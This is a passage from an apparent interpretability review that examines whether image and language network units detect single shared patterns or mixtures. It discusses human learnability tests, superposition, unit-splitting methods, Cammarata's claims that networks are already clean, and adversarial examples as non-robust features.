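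A rule's score also depends on the range of test cases. Zhang and colleagues describe a rule for a feature related to the letter "b" that scored 0.93 on held-out pieces of text but only 0.55 on a language model's whole vocabulary, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Knowing that a grouping helps the network do its task cannot show whether it is a single concept or a list of several, because lists can help too. For example, a signal that means "wheel or leg or paw" helps to separate cars, cows and cats from television sets, whether or not the three parts have anything in common. Usefulness can still rule out groupings that the network does not use.

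The ability to extend a pattern to new cases is therefore the best of the three standards. It is also the only one that people can meet without words, by sorting new examples correctly.

### Measuring what people can learn and describe

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, turned this idea into an experiment by measuring whether people could tell new members of a group of images from other images. Earlier studies had asked people whether the images in a group shared a concept and what it was, which left the answer to each person's judgement.

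In the learnability test, a participant saw ten images from a group and then two new ones, only one of which belonged to it, and chose the better fit. The group's learnability is the share of correct choices:

L = P(the participant picks x₀, given ten examples)

Here x₀ is the new image from the group. The describability test used the same pairs of new images but replaced the ten examples with a short written description D:

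S = P(the participant picks x₀, given D)

Guessing gives 50% on both. Each person could answer only one description question per group per day, to keep them from learning a group through repeated descriptions. Almost 26,000 people took part across all the tests.

The groups came from two networks, SeLa and MoCo, which were trained on images without human labels. SeLa sorts images into groups as part of its training. MoCo does not, so the researchers grouped its images by how similar the network's internal outputs were. Each method divided the ImageNet training images into 3,000 groups. The definitions also apply to a single filter, whose group would be all the images that activate it above some threshold.

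Laina and colleagues compared the groups with ImageNet's 1,000 labels through a measure called purity:

Π = 1 − H / log 1000

H is the entropy of the labels in a group, and it rises as the labels become more mixed. If every image has the same label, H is 0 and purity is 1. If n labels are equally common, H is log n, so 32 equally common labels give a purity of about 0.5. The researchers tested ten groups from each of seven purity ranges. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when a person had written the description and the wrong image came from anywhere outside the group.

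| Purity | SeLa, from examples | SeLa, from description | MoCo, from examples | MoCo, from description |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

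Mixed labels were a poor sign that a group lacked a common pattern. A group in the 0.5–0.6 range is as mixed as one with 16 to 32 equally common labels, but people still extended such groups correctly about 97% of the time. One SeLa group consisted of babies, which ImageNet has no label for, so its most frequent label was "bassinet". Another seemed to contain things made of felt, and a third seemed to contain black circles. Dogs were grouped mostly by fur, colour, pose or surroundings, and less by breed. The official labels within each of these groups differed, but ordinary words could describe what the images shared. The labels "wheel", "leg" and "paw" could differ for the same reason.

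People scored 89.8% on the least pure MoCo groups when they learned them from examples and 78.3% when they worked from descriptions. These groups are the experiment's best candidates for patterns that people can pick up but not put into words. The gap of 11.5 points is much larger than the gap for 20 ordinary ImageNet categories, where people scored 99.0% from examples and 95.6% from the category's name. Differences of three or four points therefore mean little.

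But part of this gap comes from the particular descriptions. When the researchers replaced the human-written descriptions with computer-chosen captions, the score for the same MoCo groups rose from 78.3% to 83.7%, roughly halving the gap. Better descriptions might have closed more of it, as Biederman and Shiffrar's did for sexing chicks. The result is also based on only ten groups.

For the least pure SeLa groups, scores were instead higher from descriptions (84.2%) than from examples (71.8%). Laina and colleagues explain that a description such as "low quality photo" can be clearer than a few examples, because someone who sees ten blurry pictures may look for a common object and miss the blur. Finding a pattern in examples is a separate ability from applying it once someone has pointed it out. A person who fails to see what wheels, legs and paws share might therefore still recognise it from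 a description.

In a harder version of the learnability test, the wrong image came from the most similar other group. Scores fell to between 55% and 75%, so people often could not see why the network had separated the two groups. The network may use differences that people do not perceive, but the researchers favour a simpler explanation, that 3,000 groups are too many and the networks split some natural groups arbitrarily. They did not repeat the description test with similar groups, so the high describability scores show only that a description separates a group from random images. "A dog on grass" does that well even if it misses what distinguishes the group from a similar one.

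The groupings from SeLa and MoCo resembled each other more than either resembled the ImageNet labels. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the two networks scored 44.0 with each other, while SeLa scored 40.7 with ImageNet and MoCo scored 37.3. When the researchers divided MoCo's images into 1,000 groups instead of 3,000, its agreement with SeLa was again higher than with ImageNet. So at least some of the groupings are not products of one training method alone. But the differences are modest, and people can interpret the shared groups that the researchers show.

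The test alone cannot show whether participants recognize a shared pattern or just a list of different objects. Suppose the ten examples for a filter include wheels, legs and paws, and the new image is another wheel. A participant can choose it because it looks like one of the wheels, without seeing anything that all ten examples have in common. A participant using the description "wheel or leg or paw" would also score well. To distinguish between the two explanations, the test would need new images showing kinds of object that don't appear in the examples.

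### Whether machines have concepts that people lack

Hewitt and colleagues argue that machines have concepts people cannot name and that people need new words for them. They picture two overlapping sets, M for machine concepts and H for human concepts, each containing some concepts that the other lacks. Even concepts that seem to be in both sets usually differ between machines and humans on close inspection. They assume this without trying to prove it.

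Hewitt and colleagues' main example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. They suggest that the program had recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and that nobody yet understands. The move doesn't establish this, because a program can also find a surprising move by calculating further ahead with familiar concepts. Hewitt and colleagues have stronger support from chess, where researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters.

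New words would also guard against the bias of assuming that a machine's concepts match ours. Researchers found a unit in a language model whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the sentiment neuron. The paper proposes a separate word, sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from the human one. This is good advice for labelling, though a new word doesn't explain the concept it marks. The same caution applies to a unit that seems to have no human meaning, because giving it a single new word assumes that it detects a single thing.

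Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe any concept by combining existing words, but they argue that existing words are still not enough because long descriptions make communication impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

This is a convincing argument for inventing words, but it weakens the claim in the paper's title. If a description is always available, people can understand machine concepts with their existing vocabulary, though slowly. The reply supports "cannot name" only in the sense that no single word exists, and gives up the stronger senses. This may be too great a concession, because although any set can be described by listing its members, Hewitt and colleagues do not show that every machine concept has a description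 that would help a person recognise new cases.

Later experiments with trained words don't settle the matter either. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), models could describe a newly learned word in plain English. But *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) notes that one model's synonym for a word that produced short answers was "lack", which makes little sense to people.

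Hewitt and colleagues dispute the other opposing view, that the gap will close as models grow because larger models have already become much better at human tasks such as writing. They argue that adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause large errors, will probably persist and that people cannot reason about them. They add that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap, because people by definition do not know how to do what they cannot do.

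Neither reason is conclusive. An error caused by a tiny change may reveal a concept that people lack, or it may only reveal that the network is unreliable. Greater ability doesn't require new concepts either, since a pocket calculator uses ordinary arithmetic and still outperforms people. The opposing view has a larger weakness, which the reply only touches on. Progress on human tasks shows that machines are acquiring human concepts, so fewer concepts belong only to humans. It doesn't show that machines have fewer concepts that people lack, because a model could learn every human concept and still have many others.

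The gap between the patterns machines use and those people can name also depends on what people learn. Chess players and ophthalmologists have both learned patterns that machines used first, so the gap can shrink without any change in the machine.

The argument is about whole systems. A concept that only machines have may be spread over many units, and Freiesleben doubts that individual units represent even human concepts. Even if machines have concepts that people lack, the filter that responds to wheels, legs and paws may combine three familiar ones.

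## One shared pattern or several unrelated ones

The best-known unit with seemingly unrelated responses is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate the unit showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) concluded from these images that the unit responds to a mixture of patterns rather than to a subtle feature that cats and cars share.

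The argument relies on optimisation adding only what raises the activation. If the unit needed only a certain shape, the procedure could have drawn the bare shape without the whiskers and the shine. But a unit can respond both to a shape and to the things that usually surround it. The optimised images show that whiskers and shine add to the activation, but not whether a common shape also contributes. Testing that would require images of the shape alone. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, came to the opposite conclusion about the same unit.

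### Storing more features than there are units

The mixture explanation is incomplete without a reason why training would put cats and cars on one unit. Olah and colleagues found a possible reason in another part of InceptionV1, where a unit in a middle layer detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of the image region it covers with car windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car unit and instead spreads the car signal across several units that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, the researchers inferred that mixing them again must bring some benefit. They suggested that this mixing, which they called superposition, frees units for other tasks.

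Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in a toy model small enough to analyse completely:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present in an input. The matrix W compresses this list into h, a shorter list of unit activations, and each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The model then multiplies h by Wᵀ, which measures how far h points in each feature's direction. Adding a negative b and applying ReLU sets weak readings to zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x.

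Suppose that three units have to store four features, namely three breeds of dog and cars. Each breed gets a unit of its own, and cars get a weight of 0.58 on all three. With b set to −0.58 for every feature, the model gives these readings:

| Input | Activations of the three units | Readings for breeds A, B, C | Reading for cars |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Breed A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.42, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.42 |
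| Breeds A and B together | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42, 0.42, 0 | 0.58 |

Inspecting these units one at a time would show that each responds to a different breed of dog and to cars. Later layers can still tell dogs from cars, because a dog activates one unit and a car activates all three. This fails when two breeds appear together, which produces a false reading for a car.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, any two coincide in 1 of 10,000 inputs (0.01 × 0.01). The three possible pairs of breeds produce a false car in about 3 of 10,000 inputs, while 100 of 10,000 contain a real one. If each feature were present in half of all inputs, two or more breeds would appear in half of them, and the car reading would be useless. Sharing units therefore causes few errors only when features are rare. Larger layers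 also have more room for features to share units. A layer of m units has only m directions at right angles to one another, but Olah and colleagues point out that the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with m.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition, as the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two units store two features, with cats in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and cars in the direction (0.71, −0.71). The first unit responds to both, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity mainly to networks' freedom to choose directions like these. The paper adds that applying a function such as ReLU to each unit separately encourages networks to line features up with units, though the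 alignment is incomplete.

Units can also become polysemantic by accident. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, name training noise and penalties that favour sparse solutions as causes unrelated to a shortage of units. As a simplified example, suppose each feature ends up on the unit that happened to respond to it most strongly before training. With 100 features and 1,000 units, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same unit. About five pairs would share a unit even though some 900 units remained free.

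### What each explanation predicts

The shared-pattern and mixture explanations lead to different expectations about a unit such as the one for cats and cars:

| Evidence | If the unit detects one shared pattern | If the unit carries a mixture |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Upstream connections | The same units in earlier layers drive all the responses | Different earlier units drive the response to cats and the response to cars |
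| In-between stimuli | An image with only the common element activates the unit | An image with neither a cat nor a car pattern leaves it inactive |
| Top-activating examples | The examples have a property in common | The examples form separate clusters |
| Retrained networks | The same grouping comes back | Cats share a unit with something else |

Upstream connections can help show whether the wheel, leg and paw filter responds to one pattern or several. If the filter adds up three earlier maps, for spokes, poles and toes, then a wheel's activation of 4 comes entirely from the spokes map, and a leg's activation of 4 comes entirely from the poles map. If the filter instead detects where an object meets the ground, a single earlier map could supply the 4 in both cases.

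A unit can have separate connections for something that everyone regards as one thing, so separate connections don't prove that it responds to unrelated patterns. Olah and colleagues describe units in InceptionV1 that respond to dogs' heads facing either way. Over three layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing heads through two mirrored pathways that suppress each other, and then combines them. Shared connections are not conclusive either, because the earlier unit that supplies both responses may itself respond to several unrelated patterns.

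In-between stimuli test the shared-pattern explanation most directly if someone can guess the common element and draw it. Without a guess, researchers can gradually blend a cat's face into the front of a car and measure the unit's activation. A dip in the middle suggests two patterns, since neither is intact halfway through. The absence of a dip is weaker evidence for a shared pattern, because a unit that responds to two patterns may not show a dip either. If it receives 4 from a cat detector or 4 from a car detector, it will also receive 4 in total when the halfway image activates each detector at half strength.

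Clusters among a unit's top-activating examples are easy to find, but they do little to show whether the unit responds to one shared pattern or several unrelated ones. A unit that detects contact with the ground would also have separate clusters, because photographs of wheels look different from photographs of paws. Only a lack of clusters is informative, and it counts against the unit responding to several unrelated patterns.

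Training a second network from a different random start can help test whether the features that activate a unit share a pattern. If a network has too few units and must combine unrelated features, many combinations should be almost equally good, so the second network should make different ones. With 500 units and random assignment, two given features would share a unit 1 time in 500. A grouping that recurred across networks would therefore suggest a shared pattern. Olah and colleagues found some of the same units in several other image networks, such as detectors for curves at particular angles, but the cat and car unit is not among the recurring units they list.

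Gong and colleagues (2026) undermine this test with their finding that patterns of interference, the ways unrelated features overlap, recur across models. A grouping can therefore recur even if its members have nothing in common. A plausible reason is that features sharing a unit interfere least when they seldom appear together, and similar training data contain similar pairs of such features. Cats and car fronts would be good candidates for sharing a unit in any collection of photographs that mostly show one thing at a time. Failure to recur is still evidence against a shared pattern, but it is weak evidence because a second network may solve the same task without that pattern.

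### Splitting units into parts

Several methods try to separate the patterns within a unit automatically. All of them can divide a unit's responses into tidy groups, so the groups are evidence of several unrelated patterns only if the method would give a different result for a unit with one shared pattern.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used upstream connections. They studied units near the output of three ResNets, a widely used family of image networks. For each of a unit's 100 top images, they calculated how much every unit in the layer below contributed to the activation:

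Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the activation of the lower unit i, and the derivative is the rate at which Aₖ, the activation of the unit under study, changes with it. Each image gives a list of contributions, and the method sorts the 100 lists into two clusters. For unit 1929 of one network, one cluster contained lipsticks and the other wild boars. The researchers checked the clusters with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which places similar images close together. By this measure, clusters based on contributions were more compact and better separated than clusters based on the layer's activations, which reflect everything in the picture and not only what affects the unit under study.

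The method divides every unit's images into two clusters, even for a unit that responds only to lines, so a split alone doesn't show that a unit responds to several unrelated patterns. The evidence for a mixture is the distance between the clusters, but CLIP measures how different the images look, which doesn't reliably show whether they share a property.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* presents unit 1506 as a typical polysemantic unit that responds to clock faces, tall birds that walk on the ground, and combination locks. Dreyer and colleagues describe the two clusters they found as white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. If that description is right, the objects seem unrelated when listed but have white spots in common, which people can name. The two clusters still had different upstream connections, as did the left-facing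 and right-facing dogs' heads.

Gupta and Kumar combine three measures into a score, the Polysemanticity Index. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a unit, convert them into lists of numbers with CLIP, and sort them into two to five clusters. The index is a product:

PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

Ŝ measures how well separated the clusters are, Q̂ measures how closely they match the dataset's class labels, and D̂ measures how clearly the best text description for each cluster fits better than the next best. The researchers compare each measure with results from scrambled data and rescale it so that 0.5 means chance and values near 1 mean far above chance. A unit at chance on all three therefore scores 0.5³, or 0.125.

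In the last block of a ResNet, the index ranked a real unit above a scrambled one 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% in the block before. Deeper units also generally scored higher. One high-scoring unit's patches split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage.

These figures show that the top patches have structure, but patches that share a single pattern would have structure too. A filter for ground contact would score high on the index, because its clusters of wheels, legs and paws would match the clear labels "car", "cow" and "cat". A mixture of patterns that people cannot name would score low. The paper also reports that Ŝ perfectly separates the original patches from scrambled ones, which is puzzling. The researchers scramble the patches by rotating them all together in CLIP's space, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. Ŝ depends only on those distances,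 so it should be about the same for both sets. The results for Q̂ alone (93.4%) and D̂ alone (87.4%) are easier to interpret.

The ranking of units also depended on the set-up. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original, and using a different text model changed D̂ so much that the correlation was 0.21.

Gupta and Kumar then tested ten high-scoring units. They replaced the patch that most activated a unit with another patch and measured the change. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 of the unit's usual range, while a patch from the unit's other cluster lowered it. They conclude that the clusters cause the activation. But patches from both clusters came from the same list of strongest activations, so under either explanation both should have kept the unit highly active. The drop suggests that a patch's effect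 depends on the picture around it, and the experiment was not designed to separate the effect of the surrounding picture from that of the cluster.

For language models, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations and sorts them by meaning into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster. The unit counts as having one concept if the five descriptions are similar and as polysemantic if they differ. Seven people who labelled clusters for eight units and features broadly agreed with the automatic scores. For example, one GPT-2 XL unit got 0.40 from a person and 0.38 from the method, on a scale where 1 means a single concept.

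The researchers tested each of the five descriptions by checking whether text written to fit it activated the unit more than random text did. On GPT-2 XL, the best of the five passed this test 85% of the time, compared with 64% for an earlier method that writes only one description. The average of the five was 65%, so much of the improvement comes from having several attempts and keeping the best.

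The method also detects only differences in meaning that a language model can put into words. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss patterns that ordinary vocabulary describes poorly, which are the kind that the shared-pattern explanation proposes. In their opening example, a unit that others had listed as possibly having a single meaning gets separate descriptions for quantities and for the indefinite articles "a" and "an". These could be unrelated, but "a" also indicates a quantity of one. Similar doubts apply to *NeuronScope*, which reports well-separated clusters of meaning for a unit in Llama 3.1.

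For some units, a single shared pattern is harder to find. *DUNE* describes a unit whose automatic label was "mathematical limits and infinity", although its top passages included the name of a chicken restaurant and a sentence about the federal no-fly list. The method split the unit into parts for cries of distress, sports scores, measurements, definitions in computer code and copyright notices. Several of these involve numbers, but cries of distress do not.

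Sparse autoencoders split units in another way, by finding directions in a whole layer. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on 5 billion activations from the network's early layers. One unit in those layers responds to curves at two very different angles, which researchers had long suspected was due to superposition. The autoencoder split the unit's response mainly into three features, one for each angle and one for both. Gorton suspected that the combined feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on feature activity. As the penalty increased, the combined feature became weaker and the single-angle features became stronger.

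This fits the mixture explanation, but it is evidence about the layer more than about the unit. Suppose one filter in a layer detects ground contact, while others distinguish wheels from legs. An autoencoder could then learn a wheel feature and a leg feature that both include the ground-contact filter. The filter would seem to detect two patterns, although it detects only one. The stronger penalty doesn't rule this out, because it changes only how the autoencoder describes the activations, not the unit itself.

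Another unit in the network responds to the boundaries of objects, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. Gorton's autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a feature for fur boundaries at the same angle. People would call these features related, so the method also splits units whose responses share an obvious description.

### Apparent mixtures with a common cause

The word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. A unit in a language model that responds to both uses may simply detect the word, but it would look polysemantic to someone who sorts its top examples by meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines how often this happens in GPT-2. The study first used word identity alone to find units that respond to particular words, then separately measured whether their activation depended on the word's meaning. For 67.3% of these units, activation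 was largely independent of meaning, and only 0.1% responded clearly more strongly to one meaning. The study concludes that the units flagged by measures of polysemanticity mostly detect word forms.

A further test measured how much information groups of units carry. A simple classifier using the activations of units that favour no particular meaning identified the word 85% of the time but its meaning only 42% of the time, close to chance. Using units that favour one meaning, it identified the meaning 91% of the time.

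Ablation gave a less even result. The study covered 53 words with two meanings and removed 142 units at a time. Removing the units for one meaning raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 2.62 points on text with that meaning and barely affected text with the other. Removing the units for the second meaning had an effect of only 0.55 points on text with that meaning, while removing random units changed the same measure by 0.64 points in the opposite direction. The evidence that removing units for a meaning specifically affects that meaning is therefore strong for the first meaning and weak for the second.

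The word form is a shared pattern that the sorting method had hidden, and it is easy to name because the name is the word itself. The same could happen with images. If someone sorts examples by the object they show, a unit that detects a colour, a texture or a position will seem to respond to a mixture of objects.

The shared pattern can also be the word likely to come next. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a language-model unit that responds to the *Titanic* and seemed to have several other, unrelated functions. Many of those other responses occurred where the next word was likely to be "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

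In language models, inputs that look unrelated may well activate the same unit because they call for the same output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each unit of the kind they study adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running state. The unit's effect can therefore differ only in size and sign, whatever activates it. In a companion piece, they found that units rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

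### The case that most units are not mixtures

Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, goes much further and argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Zhang and colleagues summarise Cammarata's essay as arguing that seemingly polysemantic units often detect one coherent pattern, which is part of the claim but not the main explanation.

The first evidence to reinterpret is the car signal in the dog units, which was the original example of superposition. In the toy model, storing cars across dog units is useful only because Wᵀ recovers them. Cammarata found that nothing later in InceptionV1 uses that combination of units, and knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. If Cammarata is right, the network was not storing cars there for later use, and the signal was mistaken for superposition.

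The retraining experiments matter more. Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later improvements in network design, and judged 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of units had caused the mixing, a better design with no extra units should not have removed nearly all of it. The essay's explanation is that the original design made the later layers hard to train.

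Comparing networks of different sizes supports the same conclusion. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, Cammarata found that small networks used broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate units for particular kinds. Superposition predicts that smaller networks would instead combine more unrelated features.

For the apparent mixtures that remain, the essay proposes a third explanation, neither a shared pattern nor a mixture, in which units grow by extension during training. It calls this process recursive generalisation. One language-model unit first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step has a reason, but no single pattern covers all three. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would be right that they have nothing in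 common, but wrong to conclude that the combination was arbitrary. An accurate description of such a unit would have to give its history or list its branches.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of unit "poles" have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a unit's activation, either positive or negative. Earlier counts were far lower. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, short automatic explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 (1.7%) of GPT-2's 307,000 units. Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference, but so does counting by pole, because a unit that outputs positive numbers for one thing and negative numbers for something unrelated counts as two poles with one function each. Cammarata stresses that the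 estimate also depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one function.

A more systematic companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), traced which earlier units drive each unit of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which later units use its output. The researchers, who include Cammarata, grouped each unit's responses by these connections instead of by the meaning of the text. Most units had only one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. But the researchers say that some units are "genuinely polysemantic". They also suggest that responses that look unrelated at first may share a regularity that becomes visible once someone understands what the unit contributes to.

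Part of their case is that weak activations, where a unit's responses tend to be most varied, hardly matter. In one model, setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the layers they studied to zero raised prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many units each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% in the original study. The number needed per word or word fragment, however, rose about twentyfold. These results don't directly test whether a given unit is a mixture, but they make it less safe to ignore weaker activations in other models.

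Other researchers object to the essay's broader claims. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report that draws on *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood. Hilton's estimate is about whole models, and most of a model's units could each have one function even if the model as a whole were not understood.

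The same report gives Cammarata's new explanation of the cat and car unit, that it detects a V shape cats and cars have in common. This is easy to test. Plain drawings of a V and other objects with a V should activate the unit, and a car front without the V should activate it much less. The explanation also has to account for the cat legs in the original description, perhaps because the gap between two legs forms an upside-down V. Until someone reports such tests, the whiskers and shiny metal in the optimised images are still evidence for a mixture. If the V explanation is right, the unit detects one shared pattern that people can name but overlooked for years.

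## Image patterns that networks use and people do not see

The V shape that may drive the cat and car unit is easy to see once someone points it out. The shared-pattern explanation also allows for patterns that people would miss even then, which is the strongest sense of "cannot name". If image networks use any such patterns, the explanation is more plausible for a puzzling unit, but this wouldn't show that the unit detects one.

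### Adversarial examples

The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause large errors. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network labelled a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people could not detect. The method for making such images resembles activation maximisation, but it starts from a photograph, raises the network's score for a wrong class and keeps the total change below a limit.

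An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, and even gets the same wrong label from them. Researchers long suspected that these errors came from accidental details that a network had memorised in training, but in that case each network should make its own errors.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations change patterns that really do help to predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

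E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the most damaging change δ that the limit allows:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose positive scores indicate cats and negative scores indicate dogs. Ear shape scores 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, while a faint texture scores 0.2 and −0.2. Both features help classify ordinary photographs, so training that rewards only accuracy favors using both. If an alteration can shift either score by up to 0.3, a cat's ears still score at least 1.7, but its texture score can fall to −0.1, which indicates a dog.

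### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether the faint features predict real classes, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on nothing else. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on the original photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a target class at random, such as "cat".
3. Alter the photograph slightly until the network classifies it as a cat.
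4. Save the altered photograph with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The largest alteration allowed, if spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 colour values, would change each value by less than 1% of its range. A person who looks at the new training set therefore sees dogs, ships and frogs with random labels, and could learn nothing about cats from it.

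In a second version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every dog image was labelled "frog". The researchers also repeated both versions on a subset of ImageNet whose classes they had merged into nine. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet classes |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
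| Altered photographs, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories.

In the random version, the faint alterations were almost the only thing that connected the photographs with their labels. The new network still recognised most ordinary photographs correctly. If the alterations had merely exploited a fault in the first network, photographs of real cats would not have contained the same patterns, and the new network would have had to guess.

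One objection is that the alterations may have added a weak trace of something visible, such as a slightly cat-like outline. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that it contributes a small amount of accuracy. Their control experiment also suggests this. They made the alterations with a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which relies mainly on robust features, and the random version still gave 25.2% accuracy.

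The next-class version answers this objection better, because its visible features point to the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible dogs labelled "frog" would call ordinary dogs frogs. The new network gave the next class for only 16.2% of test photographs and the correct class for 43.7%. When the alterations came from the resistant network, the figures were 65.5% for the next class and 5.8% for the correct one.

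The experiment shows that networks can use patterns too faint for people to notice, but not that people are unable to perceive them. A feature counts as non-robust if a small change can easily reverse it, whether or not people can perceive it. Some of these features may be fine textures that people could see but ignore. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle alterations can influence people's judgements.

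Other adversarial images contain visible patterns that look meaningless, such as television static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can reliably predict the labels that machines give to such images. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell to nearly chance after controlling for which images and answer options were used. People had partly been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

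### What the faint patterns could be

Some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that do not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the real classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that useful faint patterns exist.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the 2019 result and looked for a way to separate the two kinds of alteration. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and measured how much each alteration changed the copies' answers. An alteration that hardly changed those answers probably exploited a peculiarity of the original network. Very small alterations often exploited such peculiarities, while larger ones mostly changed patterns that the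 copies also used.

Random shifts, rotations, mirroring and colour changes also affected the two kinds differently. The network still gave ordinary adversarial examples their false label 95.1% of the time, but it did so only 3.9% of the time for those designed not to fool the copies, and usually went back to the correct answer.

Whether a pattern is useful may depend on how a network is trained. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made training sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them with several different goals. Both kinds of feature worked well in ordinary training, which uses class labels. The other goals did not use labels. One of them, contrastive learning, trains a network to give similar outputs for different versions of the same image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way on non-robust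 features reached 43% of the accuracy of one trained on complete photographs, compared with 79% for robust features. With the least favourable goal, the figure for non-robust features was 31%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They assume that a truly useful feature should help whatever the goal, which is debatable. For example, one of their goals was to remove random noise from images, and noise might drown out a faint pattern. Their results suggest that the patterns are less widely useful, but networks trained with class labels still use them, and the network with the wheel, leg and paw filter was trained this way.

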